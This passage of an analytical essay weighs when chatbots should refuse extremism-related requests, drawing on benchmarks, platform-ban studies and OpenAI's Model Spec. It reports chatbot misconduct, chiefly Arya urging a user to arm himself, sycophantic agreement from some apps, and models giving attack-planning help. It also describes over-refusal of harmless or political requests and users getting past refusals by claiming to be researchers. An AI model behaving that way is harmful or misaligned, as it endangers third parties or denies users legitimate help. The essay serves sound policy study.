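Suppose a million users ask for the defence, and reading it would lead ten of them to support violence. Suppose also that if the chatbot refuses, half the users give up, 40% read an equally persuasive defence elsewhere, and 10% turn to another chatbot that is five times as likely to persuade them. Nine people would still come to support violence, four because of the equivalent text and five because of the other chatbot. If 20% went to the more persuasive chatbot and 30% found an equivalent text, the total would be 13 rather than ten, and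 refusing would do more harm than answering.

These numbers are invented, and they don't account for the possibility that susceptible users are more determined than others to find the material. If they are, refusing would achieve even less.

### How chatbots respond to extreme ideas

In ISD's test of ten AI systems, two analysts played users who raised antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. Some of these users were curious, some were already convinced of the ideas, and some wanted to act on them. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts, and the test produced about 1,800 replies. The analysts scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and counted a score of 4 or more as high-risk.

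Most of the high-risk replies came from Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of Arya's 180 replies, 162 were high-risk, compared with 54 of 1,620, or one in 30, from the nine mainstream systems together. Companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, gave high-risk replies about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude gave none, but Gemini gave 14.

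More than half of the high-risk replies endorsed or introduced a conspiracy theory. ISD reports that no system encouraged violence, but this seems too lenient on Arya. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Arya telling a user who feared migrant crime to "Arm your household now" and form a patrol of "trusted White men".

Without Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. The score for Nomi, a companion app, rose by 1.5 points, while Claude's didn't rise at all. In a conversation about the harm feminism supposedly does to men, Nomi ended by writing, "I will no longer defend feminism." This shows how far the app went to agree with its user, though it isn't a call to violence.

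Refusals were rare. Even when the user wanted to act on his beliefs, the mainstream systems refused to continue in only about 3% of replies.

| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge with detailed guidance or resources | 37% | 1.2 |
| Shorter challenge | 13% | 1.4 |
| Refusal to continue | 2% | 1.6 |
| Other points of view, without a firm rejection | 13% | 1.8 |
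| Evasion or change of subject | 6% | 1.9 |
| Agreement without challenge | 19% | 2.6 |
| Encouragement | 9% | 4.2 |

ISD concludes that refusing to engage "does not reduce the risk of harm". The table can't establish this, because the scoring rules favour replies that argue back. One criterion for a score of 1 was explicitly rejecting the harmful premise, while a reply that set only a generic boundary fitted the description of a 2. A refusal that said nothing about the idea would therefore tend to score worse than a rebuttal, whatever its effect on a real user. The best-scoring replies also averaged 441 words, and the test couldn't show whether an angry user would read that much.

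ISD's other evidence is the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier, which left her free to use other systems and didn't change her mind. But one case doesn't show what usually happens, and closing an account is more drastic than declining a request.

After a mainstream system refused, its next reply agreed with the user 38% of the time, compared with 24% after it challenged the user and offered guidance or resources. Users may therefore sometimes get round a refusal by continuing the conversation. However, there were only 34 refusals, and some systems refused or evaded much more than others, so the pattern may reflect those systems rather than refusal itself. Evasions could also be irrelevant to what the user had said, as when Replika thanked a user for a pair of jeans after he claimed that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit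 in crimes.

### When a refusal counts as a success

The Christchurch Call's Elevate benchmark, which tested 11 chatbots, treats refusal differently. Rice told Jankowicz that Elevate has two kinds of scenario. When the user is looking for information, the benchmark tests whether the chatbot detects a risk that should lead it to refuse or leave something out. When the user is expressing a grievance, it tests whether the chatbot avoids making the user's views more extreme. The same refusal could therefore pass an Elevate scenario and get a middling score from ISD.

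Elevate's distinction makes sense, since a refusal can withhold information but can't do much for someone who is angry about losing his job. Windeler and Rice explain that, to make the scenarios realistic, the designers had them checked by a panel that included people who help others leave violent extremism. The users are still simulated, though, so the benchmark can show which replies experts consider safe but not which ones make real people less likely to support violence.

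Tests of propaganda have the same limit. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests whether models will try to persuade someone to join ISIS, for example, not whether they succeed. In the same test, Kowal and colleagues found that refusal rates changed between versions of a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on 35% of the most clearly harmful topics, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so on nearly all of them.

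### Tests of operational help

In other tests, researchers ask chatbots for help with an attack, so the results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot should discuss ideas. The best known comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN. In late 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

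Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots tested gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user 76% of the time. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said the requests should have prompted "an immediate and total refusal", according to ASIS International.

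OpenAI and Google responded that they had introduced new models since the test. The percentages may therefore not apply to current chatbots, but that doesn't show that the new models are safe. The test was also fairly small, with 720 replies in total, or about 72 for each chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

"Actionable" help from a chatbot may make little difference. For example, ChatGPT's assistance included maps of a school campus, which many schools publish. To know whether refusing would have mattered, we need to compare the chatbot's answer with what the user could have found without it.

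Tech Against Terrorism attempted this comparison in a pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models against what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time. About a third of the replies gave real help with weapons or plans for mass killing that the user couldn't have got from a normal web search, which is much better evidence that a refusal could matter.

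The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of replies, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. A developer who counted warnings as refusals would think its model was much safer than it was.

More recent tests suggest the problem has continued. In October 2026 CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five of more than 130 models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's test. A model fails this strict test if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. In November the US Government Accountability Office got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

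All these tests, whether they cover ideas or operational help, measure what chatbots write, not what real users believe or do after an answer or a refusal.

### Can a refused user find the same thing elsewhere?

A user who is refused an explanation of an extreme idea can find one elsewhere much more easily than they could find operational help. The manifestos already exist, and about one in seven people in Schumann and colleagues' UK survey had searched for content by violent extremists. *Beyond the pale* (2026) estimates that about one in 2,000 documents in a sample of AI training data contains extremist speech. Training data can include billions of documents, so the total is probably very large, though the estimate doesn't measure how quickly a user could find a particular text.

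A refused user can also try another chatbot. Kowal and colleagues' results suggest that users who were refused propaganda by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 could have got it from Gemini 3 Pro. Some freely available models refuse very little. Gab's chatbot, which agrees with antisemitic conspiracy theories, became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026, so users don't need technical skill to find it.

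Users can sometimes get around a refusal without going elsewhere, by stating a different purpose. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of otherwise identical requests when the user claimed to be doing research.

People who favour refusal can reply that inconvenience still matters, because a bored teenager who is refused an answer may give up, even though a committed extremist would keep looking. Refusing could therefore prevent a good deal of harm if such answers mainly influence people who are undecided and only mildly curious, but it prevents little if they mainly reinforce what committed people already believe.

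A second reply is that a chatbot's version of dangerous material may be more harmful than the one online. Tech Against Terrorism argues that a chatbot can recreate an old manual, add to it and then encourage the user over a long conversation, and that these small contributions add up. A chatbot could do the same with ideas, but that is a stronger reason to refuse to flatter or encourage the user than to refuse to explain a manifesto.

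### What people did after platforms banned them

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows people after a chatbot refuses them. The closest evidence comes from cases where social media companies removed extremists or whole communities.

In 2015 Reddit banned several forums, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the users of these two forums in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). More of them than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. However, the 80% reduction was measured only among people who stayed on Reddit, where the rules still applied to them.

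A community that leaves a platform may become smaller but more extreme. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities posted less after the move and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters' language also became more hostile in several ways.

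The clearest evidence of substitution concerns Parler, a social network popular on the American right. It went offline in January 2021 for more than a month, after technology companies withdrew their services following the attack on the US Capitol. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used records of online activity to compare active Parler users with similar people. On a given day, the Parler users became about 11 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe network on a computer, and about 16 points more likely on a phone. Their total use of fringe networks did not fall.

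Removing leaders may work better than removing a whole site. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, who worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed known members of hate organisations. On average, the organisations' audiences then saw and produced less hateful content. People closest to the removed members reacted with more hateful activity at first, but this faded. The study covered only activity on Facebook, so some of the hatred may have moved elsewhere.

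These studies suggest that a ban mainly works by cutting extremists off from newcomers and loosely attached followers. An explanation given in private has no such audience, so refusing to give it can't reduce harm in that way. A recruiting leaflet is more like a social media post, because other people will read it.

A refusal may also be less likely than a ban to drive someone away, because the user keeps his account and can go on to talk about something else. Closing his account is much closer to what happened with Parler, and it ends the company's chance to argue with him or refer him to a service like the one ThroughLine is developing. A ban can still be justified when someone keeps asking for help with an attack, but the company shouldn't assume that it has made him less dangerous.

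### What refusals cost other users

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking models harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%.

Most of those mistakes were silly, and a developer could fix them without making the model more dangerous. A larger benchmark, OR-Bench, suggests that others are harder to avoid. Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to write and check 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, then tested 32 models. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. Since language models judged which prompts were harmless, some of the apparent over-refusals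 may have been reasonable.

Both benchmarks mostly describe models from 2023 and 2024. Yuan and colleagues' results with safe completions suggest that developers can now avoid some of this trade-off. The chatbots in ISD's test rarely refused, but the users in that test expressed extremist views, so it doesn't show how often the same chatbots refuse historians.

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study looked at requests to criticise governments and political leaders, a kind of speech that many users have good reason to want. According to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. The requests came from a user in Australia, where all of these pamphlets would be legal.

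Even the models' 14% refusal rate for countries with permissive speech laws is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a limerick about a prime minister is not a threat to anyone. Some refusals may protect people, since a protester who hands out the pamphlet in Bangkok could go to prison, but a warning would let him decide for himself whether to take the risk.

Refusal rates also miss answers that avoid the question. Tang describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" An over-refusal benchmark would count both replies as answers.

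There is much less evidence about researchers and content moderators, although refusals could easily make their work harder. If a chatbot won't explain a coded antisemitic phrase to a moderator, he may leave a threat online. He could look the phrase up elsewhere, just as an extremist could, but he may have thousands of posts to check, so the delay would hinder him more than it would someone who wants to read one manifesto.

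*Beyond the pale* raises the related question of whether extremist texts belong in training data. Removing them might make a model less likely to produce propaganda but also worse at recognising it.

Models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot still did not comply with 58% of requests from people claiming to be researchers. This is probably right for instructions on making explosives, since anyone can claim to be a researcher and very few researchers need a chatbot's help with them. But the same caution would turn away many people with ordinary reasons for asking if it were applied to requests for a summary of a terrorist group's beliefs.

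### Which refusals have the best support

The case for refusing is strongest for operational help. Chatbots sometimes provide more than a user could find by searching, and a good answer could directly help a user kill someone. When a user has said that he wants to hurt people, refusing him this help affects hardly any harmless users. Another model may still help him, so one company's refusal isn't enough, but each careful developer reduces the number of places where he can get help.

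Some evidence also supports refusing to write new propaganda for a violent group. The studies of bans suggest that reducing extremists' reach can reduce the hatred their followers see and spread. The benefit of refusing may be small, because a recruiter can write his own leaflet and can probably find a model that will write it for him. Refusing also does little harm to historians and moderators, who can usually work with existing propaganda. It limits novelists more, and a developer could reasonably let a model write a recruiter's speech within a story.

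The evidence for refusing to explain a doctrine is weak. People can easily get the explanation elsewhere, many of those who want it have good reasons, and nobody has shown that they are safer without it. In most of the worst replies in ISD's test, the chatbot agreed with the user or encouraged him. A developer can train a chatbot to avoid this while still explaining what the user has read.

A refusal may make some people think again, and it may convince others that the doctrine contains a truth that powerful companies want to hide. Without research on refused users, we don't know which reaction is more common. There is even less evidence about refusing to discuss the argument for human extinction. ISD's conversations were about hostility to Jews, women and migrants, and the studies of bans followed political and hateful communities. None of this research covers people who ask a chatbot whether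 life is worth starting and are refused an answer.

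## How an AI system can weigh a request

Developers have to decide in advance how their chatbots should treat a manifesto, a leaflet or a threat, and they do this partly through written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation, intentions or what they will do with the answer. A rule can make the model's replies more predictable, but whoever writes it has to guess who will ask.

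### OpenAI's hard rules and defaults

OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override its defaults but not its hard rules. For example, a model avoids insults by default but will write some for a user who asks to be roasted, while the rule against helping to build a bomb applies whatever the user asks. The company says it adds hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary, because it expects AI to become as basic as internet infrastructure.

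The ban on aiding violent extremism is a hard rule, and the examples in the October 2025 Spec show how OpenAI wanted models to apply it. If a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS, the model should decline but offer to explain the tactics such pamphlets use, such as promising belonging and pressing readers to act quickly. A model that condemns ISIS and then writes the pamphlet still breaks the rule. A model may quote old propaganda that calls Jews parasites if it labels the quotation and explains the harm.

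In another example, a user is thinking of joining ISIS because "they say they defend traditions". The recommended reply describes the group's crimes, warns him about the law and suggests talking to someone he trusts. OpenAI considers a neutral account of how people join a mistake here, although one would be fine for a student. But the reply doesn't address the only reason he gave. It could have mentioned that ISIS blew up the shrine of the prophet Jonah in Mosul, where Muslims had worshipped for centuries.

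OpenAI is stricter about hazardous information. Its models can discuss extremism in an educational context, but they shouldn't supply restricted information even for research that seems legitimate. The company also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. That presumably rules out a campaign that sends each voter a message exploiting their fears, but not an essay defending one side of a debate.

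OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles that give users aged 13 to 17 additional protection. In August 2026, the company clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This could matter for a lonely 15-year-old who treats a chatbot as the only friend who understands his grievance.

OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are still defaults. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with no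 change to the company's "red-line" principles, including those on terrorism and manipulation. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a good guide to what OpenAI wants. He mainly criticises the new examples because many have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in a difficult case.

### What the companies' rules leave open

Other companies' usage policies were broadly similar in 2025. Anthropic prohibited users from inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism. Google prohibited content that facilitates it, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited promoting or inciting terrorism, and xAI's prohibited promoting serious harm to human life. All four would permit a history lesson about ISIS but not a real recruiting leaflet.

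AI companies' policies are vaguer about borderline requests. Words such as "promote" and "extremism" don't settle whether a model may defend armed rebellion against a dictator, or write a speech for a student who has to argue the extremist's side in a debate. OpenAI's 2025 rule on extremism mentions news, history and education but not fiction, while its rule on gore allows for artistic contexts. Usage policies also mainly govern what people may do with a product, so a ban on promoting terrorism limits what a novelist may publish but doesn't help the model decide whether to believe a user who says he is a novelist.

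Anthropic also has a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules about actions. A model with good judgement may handle an unforeseen request better than one that follows rules, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what it will do or show that it has made a mistake.

Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules, using each developer's model as a judge. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but the Google rules were written for a 2022 research chatbot. Some failures were due to badly worded rules. One OpenAI rule called for disclaimers and generic advice in emergencies, so the judges marked models down for explaining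 how to perform CPR.

### Comparing an answer with a refusal

A simple model of the decision can help with cases that the rules leave open. Suppose N people send a chatbot the same request. Let q be the share of them who are susceptible, and d the added chance that a susceptible user commits a serious act if the chatbot answers instead of refusing. L is the loss from such an act, and b is the average benefit of an answer to each person who asks. Answering is better if:

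N × b > N × q × d × L

N is on both sides, so it cancels out:

b > q × d × L

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a summary of a manifesto is susceptible, and a summary raises that person's chance of killing someone by one in 100,000. Suppose also that preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use. The expected harm is then 10 cents per request (1/1,000 × 1/100,000 × $10 million). If a summary is worth $1 to the average person who asks for it, the chatbot should answer.

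With 100 million requests, the expected toll is one death. Under the argument from scale, that death is a reason to refuse, but the argument omits the $100 million of benefit to everyone else. A company with 1,000 requests faces the same choice with smaller numbers, $1,000 of benefit against $100 of expected harm. Scale therefore doesn't favour refusing, but it makes mistakes more consequential, so a company with many users should spend more on checking its estimates.

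Many people will dislike weighing a death against millions of small conveniences. Governments make a similar trade-off when they set speed limits. But drivers share the risk they create, while the victim of an attack may never have used the chatbot. Someone who agrees with Howard about third parties could give the victim's loss extra weight by raising L. A follower of Scanlon's 1972 principle would reject the calculation because it includes harm that happens only through persuasion.

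### Why the estimate of d matters most

The numbers in the example are invented, and some are harder to estimate than others. The company could survey users about what an answer is worth to them. It knows much less about how far a summary changes a reader's chance of killing someone, because the experiments on extremist media measured attitudes, not violence. Here is how the result changes with d if everything else stays the same.

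| Added chance of a killing (d) | Expected harm per request | Better choice if b is $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.01 | Answer |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.10 | Answer |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | Refuse |

Suppose the company's highest plausible estimate of d is 1,000 times its lowest, while its estimates of q and L each span a factor of 10 and that of b spans a factor of four. In powers of ten, those ranges are 3, 1, 1 and 0.6. If the errors are independent and have the same shape, each contributes to the total variance in proportion to the square of its range, so d accounts for about 79% of it (9 ÷ 11.36). Better research on d would therefore help far more than a better survey of users.

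The company also has to consider less likely values of d, and doing so makes the precautionary argument more precise. Suppose it is 90% confident that d is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The expected harm is about $1.01 (0.9 × $0.01 + 0.1 × $10), so refusing is slightly better, even though d is probably tiny.

But d could be negative, because a refusal may send a user to a worse source or end a conversation that would have calmed him. If the company thinks there is also a 10% chance that answering *lowers* the risk by one in 1,000, the two unlikely possibilities cancel out, and answering is clearly better. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to default to inaction when two hard rules conflict, which is simple but safe only if inaction is safe.

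A developer can also choose something between a full answer and a refusal, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Suppose d is one in 10,000 for a full answer, and the benefit and the harm are both $1. Adding good objections might annoy some users and cut the benefit to 90 cents, but if it also halved d, the harm would fall to 50 cents. The chatbot would then do 40 cents more good per request than if it refused. The case for adding objections depends on their halving d, and nobody has measured whether they do.

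### When the number of requests does matter

Irreversible catastrophes are an exception. Suppose each answer to some question about viruses has a one in a billion chance of leading to a pandemic that kills most of humanity. After a million answers the chance of that pandemic is about 0.1%, but after a billion it is about 63%. Answering a billion times could still have positive expected value if the benefits were large enough. But a society can't recover from such a loss, so it may reasonably decide to accept at most, say, a 1% total chance of it. That limit would allow only about 10 million answers.

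This exception applies mainly to operational help with weapons that could kill on that scale. The subject of the argument for human extinction isn't enough to qualify it, because accepting the argument doesn't make a reader any more able to cause extinction. Treating the argument as a catastrophic risk would repeat the mistake of the *Dennis* formula.

Scale also matters when each additional output adds less benefit but just as much harm. A team that trains software to detect propaganda might want 1,000 new recruiting leaflets as examples. Suppose each of the first 1,000 is worth $2, each one after that is worth 10 cents, and every leaflet does 50 cents of expected harm. Writing 1,000 leaflets then has a net benefit of $1,500, but writing 10,000 has a net harm of $2,100. Explaining a doctrine to students is different, because the millionth student to understand it benefits as much as the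 first.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of requests if a message helps people coordinate, as radio did in Rwanda. It can grow more slowly if the few susceptible people have already seen the material.

### Six requests

The table shows roughly what each of the three positions recommends. The second request appears twice because it comes from two very different users.

| Request | Answer freely | Restrict | Answer while arguing back |
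|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a manifesto | Summarise it, including its appeal | Describe its claims without its rhetoric | Summarise it and correct its errors |
| Best case for pro-mortalism, from a student | Give the strongest version | Give an outline | Give the strongest version, then objections |
| The same, from someone in despair | Respond to the despair | Respond to the despair | Respond to the despair |
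| Recruiting leaflet for a violent group | Write it, on Scanlon's 1972 principle | Refuse | Refuse, but explain how such leaflets work |
| The same leaflet for a novel | Write it | Help with the scene but not the leaflet | Write it as part of the scene |
| Angry user asks if violence is justified | Discuss both sides | Decline to defend violence | Take the grievance seriously and argue against violence |
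| User names a target | Refuse to help | Refuse and alert a human reviewer | Refuse and try to talk him out of it |

### The manifesto

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made an exception for text that the user provides. A model could summarise or translate a pasted document even if it was not allowed to write a similar one. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the text, so a summary adds little risk. The model was not supposed to use a title or link to retrieve forbidden material itself.

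This reasoning works well for a two-page text but less well for a manifesto of several hundred pages, because hardly anyone would finish the original and many people might read a clear one-page version. Describing the claims in plain words would reduce this risk.

The answer should change if the user wants a version to post online, or if he wrote the manifesto himself. OpenAI's exception covers correcting grammar, so it is unclear what a model should do with a user's own draft. If the draft announces an attack, the chatbot should respond to the plan instead of correcting the grammar.

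### The case for pro-mortalism

Pro-mortalism is the view that it is usually better for people who are already alive to die sooner. It goes further than the argument for extinction, which is only about whether to create new people. A student writing an essay against pro-mortalism needs the strongest case for it and the main objection, which is that people who exist have plans and relationships that death would destroy, so a life could be worth continuing even if it had not been worth starting. An AI system can explain both without mentioning any method of suicide.

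Suicide is much more common than terrorism, so q is higher here. If one in 100 people who ask is at risk, instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm is ten times as large for the same d and L. This is a good reason to include the objections, which are almost no burden to the other 99 people.

Even a strong defender of free discussion can agree that a chatbot shouldn't give a user in despair arguments for dying. But a bare refusal would be a poor response too. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models never to change the subject or end the conversation when a user discusses his mental health. Models should also notice indirect signs that a user may be suicidal. If he writes that he has lost his job, can't pay his rent and wants to know where to buy rope, the model should respond to that possibility instead of naming a shop.

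Some users have both an academic and a personal interest in a dangerous idea. A student who wants help with an essay on pro-mortalism might mention that it is the only thing that has made sense to him since his father died. The chatbot should ask how he is before it helps with the essay. If he asks what is wrong with the argument, it can tell him straight away, since he would benefit from a good counterargument more than most users.

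### The leaflet and the novel

Suppose a recruiter hands out 500 copies of a leaflet, and each does 10 cents of expected harm, as the summary did in the earlier example. One request then does $50 of expected harm. The recruiter benefits, but few people would count his success as a benefit to society, so b is close to zero.

When someone asks an AI system to write a political leaflet, the group it is for matters more than its tone. A furious leaflet for a lawful party that wants less immigration is ordinary politics, and a chatbot that refuses to write it is taking sides. If the group carries out attacks, even a politely worded leaflet helps it recruit.

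OpenAI has also changed how a model should refuse. Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier version of its Spec that limited most refusals to one sentence. In the later ISIS example, the model also offers to describe the warning signs of recruitment and ways to counter it. This offer is of little use to a recruiter, but it helps a worried mother who phrased her question badly far more than a one-sentence refusal would.

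A novelist may want the same leaflet. Suppose it is worth $5 to a novelist and does $50 of harm if it goes to a recruiter posing as one. Writing it does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in 11 of the people who say they are writing a novel are recruiters (50 × 1/11 = 5 × 10/11). The share may be much lower at first. But once recruiters learn that this claim works, more of them will make it, which could push the share above one in 11.

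The chatbot can avoid some of this problem by making the leaflet less useful outside the book, for example by inventing the group and its enemy and showing the leaflet through the eyes of a character who is half persuaded by it. A novelist often needs this anyway. Someone who insists on a standalone page that names a real group and a real minority gives the chatbot reason to doubt him.

Asking the user whether he is really a novelist would achieve little, because a liar would say yes. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids models to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The chatbot can instead ask who reads the leaflet and what happens next, because the answers would help it write the scene.

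### The angry user

A user who has just lost a court case asks whether violence against a corrupt system is ever justified. Most people think it sometimes is, as with the French Resistance. A chatbot that denied this would be wrong, and the user might stop listening. But if it talked only about the Resistance, the user might think it was comparing their judge to the Nazis.

Under the October 2026 Spec, as Constantin describes it, a model can take a side when someone asks it to, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In this case, it could acknowledge that the ruling may have been unfair, explain why his situation is nothing like an occupation, and tell him how to appeal. Unlike an essay on political violence, this would also address his grievance.

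OpenAI's 2025 examples include a user who writes only that he wants to shoot someone. In the recommended reply, the assistant suggests that he talk to someone he trusts or seek professional support. OpenAI considers a bare refusal slightly worse. The serious mistake would be to ask whether he already has a gun or wants advice on getting one.

If a user asking about the ethics of rebellion turns out to be a politics student with an essay due, the chatbot can discuss the subject at length, but a user who mentions a judge's address has named a target.

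### The named target

Defenders of free discussion have little reason to object to a refusal here, because the user is asking for help with a particular crime. If one in 21 people who name a target intends to kill, as in the earlier invented example, and an answer raises that person's chance of killing by only one in 1,000, the expected harm is about $476 per request. Hardly any answer would be worth that much to each of the other 20.

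OpenAI's 2025 rule goes further than this calculation requires. It allows a model to work out the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is merely curious, but not for a user who says he wants to build one. Refusing him does almost nothing to stop him, because the formula is in school textbooks, so d is close to zero. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. This is sensible, because an undecided user might take cheerful help with the arithmetic as encouragement.

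The three positions differ more over what should happen after the refusal. Someone who favours restriction will want a person to review the conversation quickly and call the police if the threat is credible. Someone who favours arguing back will want the chatbot to keep talking, since the user may not have told anyone else. A company can try to do both.

The threat would be more credible if the user mentioned a date, a weapon or a trip to the target's home, and less credible if the target were a video game character or a historical figure. If the user says he was joking, the chatbot can accept this and change its tone, but it still shouldn't tell him when the judge leaves for work.
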